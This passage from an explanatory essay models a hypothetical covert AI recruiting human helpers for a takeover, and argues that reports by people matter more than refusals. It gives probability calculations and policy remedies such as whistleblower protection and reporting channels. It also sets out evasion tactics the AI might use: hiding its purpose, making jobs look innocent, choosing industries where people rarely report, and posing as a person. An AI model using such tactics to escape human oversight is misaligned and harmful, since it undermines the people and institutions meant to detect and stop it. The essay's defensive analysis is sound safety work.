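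Blocking a single method can achieve little, as a 2026 dispute over nitrogen executions shows. In June a federal judge ruled that Alabama's nitrogen procedure was unconstitutionally cruel (CBS News' *Alabama's nitrogen gas executions constitute cruel and unusual punishment, judge rules* (2026)), and the Supreme Court refused to let the state use it on Jeffery Lee. The death sentence still stood (Martin and Totenberg's *Supreme Court prohibits Alabama from using nitrogen gas for execution* (2026)). Within hours, Alabama asked for permission to use lethal injection. Its lawyers wrote that it had "not been barred from executing Lee, only from executing him by nitrogen hypoxia" (Associated Press' *Alabama seeks to execute man by lethal injection* (2026)). The state executed Lee by injection on 17 September, about three months late.

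Idaho has found a way to carry out executions without relying on drug companies or medical staff. In 2024, its execution team failed to insert a drip into Thomas Creech. Since July 2026, the state's main method has been a firing squad of law enforcement volunteers. The Death Penalty Information Center says a new law also shields Idaho's execution procedures from some kinds of judicial review.

Refusals may still have had some indirect effect by pushing states towards methods that attract lawsuits and bad publicity. Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that foreign objections to the death penalty entered the United States through the drug market, influenced public debate, and could go on to influence the courts. Miller and Mesa report that after Tennessee failed to execute Christa Pike in September 2026, a Gallup poll found 49 per cent of Americans in favour of the death penalty, the lowest share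 since 1971. But the drug shortage can't be the only cause of failed executions. Lain (2026) argues that lethal injection has caused slow and painful deaths since its introduction.

The refusals also affected patients seeking legal assisted suicide. Riley (2017), in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs*, describes how the companies' efforts created economic and regulatory hurdles to obtaining the lethal medicines some of these patients want.

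Unlike most buyers, a state government can pass a secrecy law or authorise a new method when a supplier refuses. A hidden AI can do neither, though an AI that already controlled a government could. Drug companies were able to refuse the states because they knew what the states wanted. An AI would try to keep its purpose secret, so it might avoid such refusals.

### When a rival takes the contract

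Technology workers and companies have also refused to help the American military, and other companies have done the work instead. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire in 2019. The data company Palantir took on much of the work, and Maven grew into a system the armed forces now use for planning and targeting. In 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

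In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged this in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

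OpenAI said its agreement included similar protections, though critics doubted that they were as strict. If those protections have any force, Anthropic's refusal may have influenced how the military uses AI without limiting how much it uses. A joint refusal by every leading developer would have been much harder to get around. But each company stood to gain a valuable contract if it agreed while the others refused, and the treatment of Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that refused.

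### Why reports matter more than refusals

South Carolina could make 1,300 contacts because its search was legal, so a pharmacist who disapproved could do little except decline. An AI secretly recruiting people for a takeover would be in more danger, since one person who reported it might end the scheme.

The earlier formula for exposure shows how much this matters. If each person the AI approaches accepts with probability a and makes a report that ends the scheme with probability r, its chance of finding k helpers before any report is

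(a / (a + r))^k

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI needs 20 helpers, that 5 per cent of the people it approaches accept, and that a single report stops the plan. It would have to approach about 400 people to find 20 who accept. If 1 per cent of people report it, we would expect four reports among those 400, and its chance of success is about 3 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent do, we would expect fewer than one report, and its chance is 67 per cent.

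Plain refusals only delay the AI, so even a thousand of them won't stop one that keeps asking. In the second case, 94.9 per cent of people refuse and say nothing. If one in a hundred of those people reported the request instead, the AI's chance of success would fall from 67 per cent to about 2 per cent, even if everyone who was willing to help remained willing.

The formula assumes that approaches are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the AI recruits all its helpers from one industry, where it is equally likely that 2 per cent of people would report an approach or that nobody would. The average reporting rate is still 1 per cent, but the AI's chance of success rises from 3 per cent to about 50 per cent. An AI that could tell in advance in which industries people had no habit of reporting would have a higher chance.

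The formula also counts only reports that people believe and act on. If 1 per cent of people report the AI but the authorities take only one report in ten seriously, the effective rate is 0.1 per cent and the AI's chance is back to 67 per cent. A police officer might well dismiss a caller who said an AI had hired them to photograph a building. If the report led only to the arrest of a front person, the AI might carry on with other helpers.

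Most importantly, people report only what seems wrong to them. Russia's recruited saboteurs knew they were committing crimes, and the maintainers could see that an AI agent was pressuring them, but a courier with an ordinary parcel has nothing to report. If half of the 20 jobs look innocent, only the other ten risk being reported, and at a 1 per cent reporting rate the AI's chance of avoiding any report rises from 3 to 16 per cent.

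The calculation leaves out the possibility that people who have agreed to help will change their minds, perhaps when they learn more about the job. If each of the 20 helpers had a 5 per cent chance of confessing in time to stop the scheme, the AI's chance of success would fall from 67 per cent to about 24 per cent.

### What makes people report

People need somewhere to report suspicious requests. A bank clerk can tell the compliance department, and under the new federal policy approved DNA suppliers must report flagged orders to the authorities. An electrician or freelance photographer who suspects that a client is an AI has no obvious office to call. California has taken a first step by directing its emergency services office to accept reports of serious AI safety incidents from the public and developers. Whoever receives such reports would also have to compare them, because an odd request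 may seem insignificant until similar ones are reported.

Reporting is also easier for people who won't lose their jobs over it. The same California law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the public, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. However, the protection covers only staff whose job involves managing such risks, so an engineer on another team might have to rely on more general laws.

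The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

These measures mainly protect people who work on or with AI. A technician at a DNA company or a builder at a data centre may have some protection under ordinary employment law, but such laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct. Filling an order for an AI may be legal even if the technician has good reason to worry about it. The California law lets the employees it covers report a danger whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

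Training could help people recognise a suspicious request, but lectures may not achieve much. At UC San Diego Health, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months and found that training barely reduced how often they clicked. Hofling's nurses presumably knew the dose limit, but nearly all were still ready to exceed it. Training might work better if it gave staff the advantages that Rank and Jacobson's nurses had. A DNA company could teach its technicians what the sequences they handle can do, and let them pause an order while they ask a colleague. It could also send itself fake suspicious orders and count how many staff report, as well as how many they refuse.

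A stated rule gives people a reason to refuse without having to win an argument, as matplotlib's rule did for Shambaugh. But in Hofling's study, almost every nurse was ready to break a hospital rule against telephone orders from unknown doctors. People are more likely to follow a rule if no employee can complete the action alone, and if managers thank those who cause a delay by following it.

A company could require a named human to approve any release of money, materials or access, and tell staff to report anyone who asks them to keep such a request secret. It would do better to apply both rules to all such requests than only to those from AI, because an AI could pretend to be a person.
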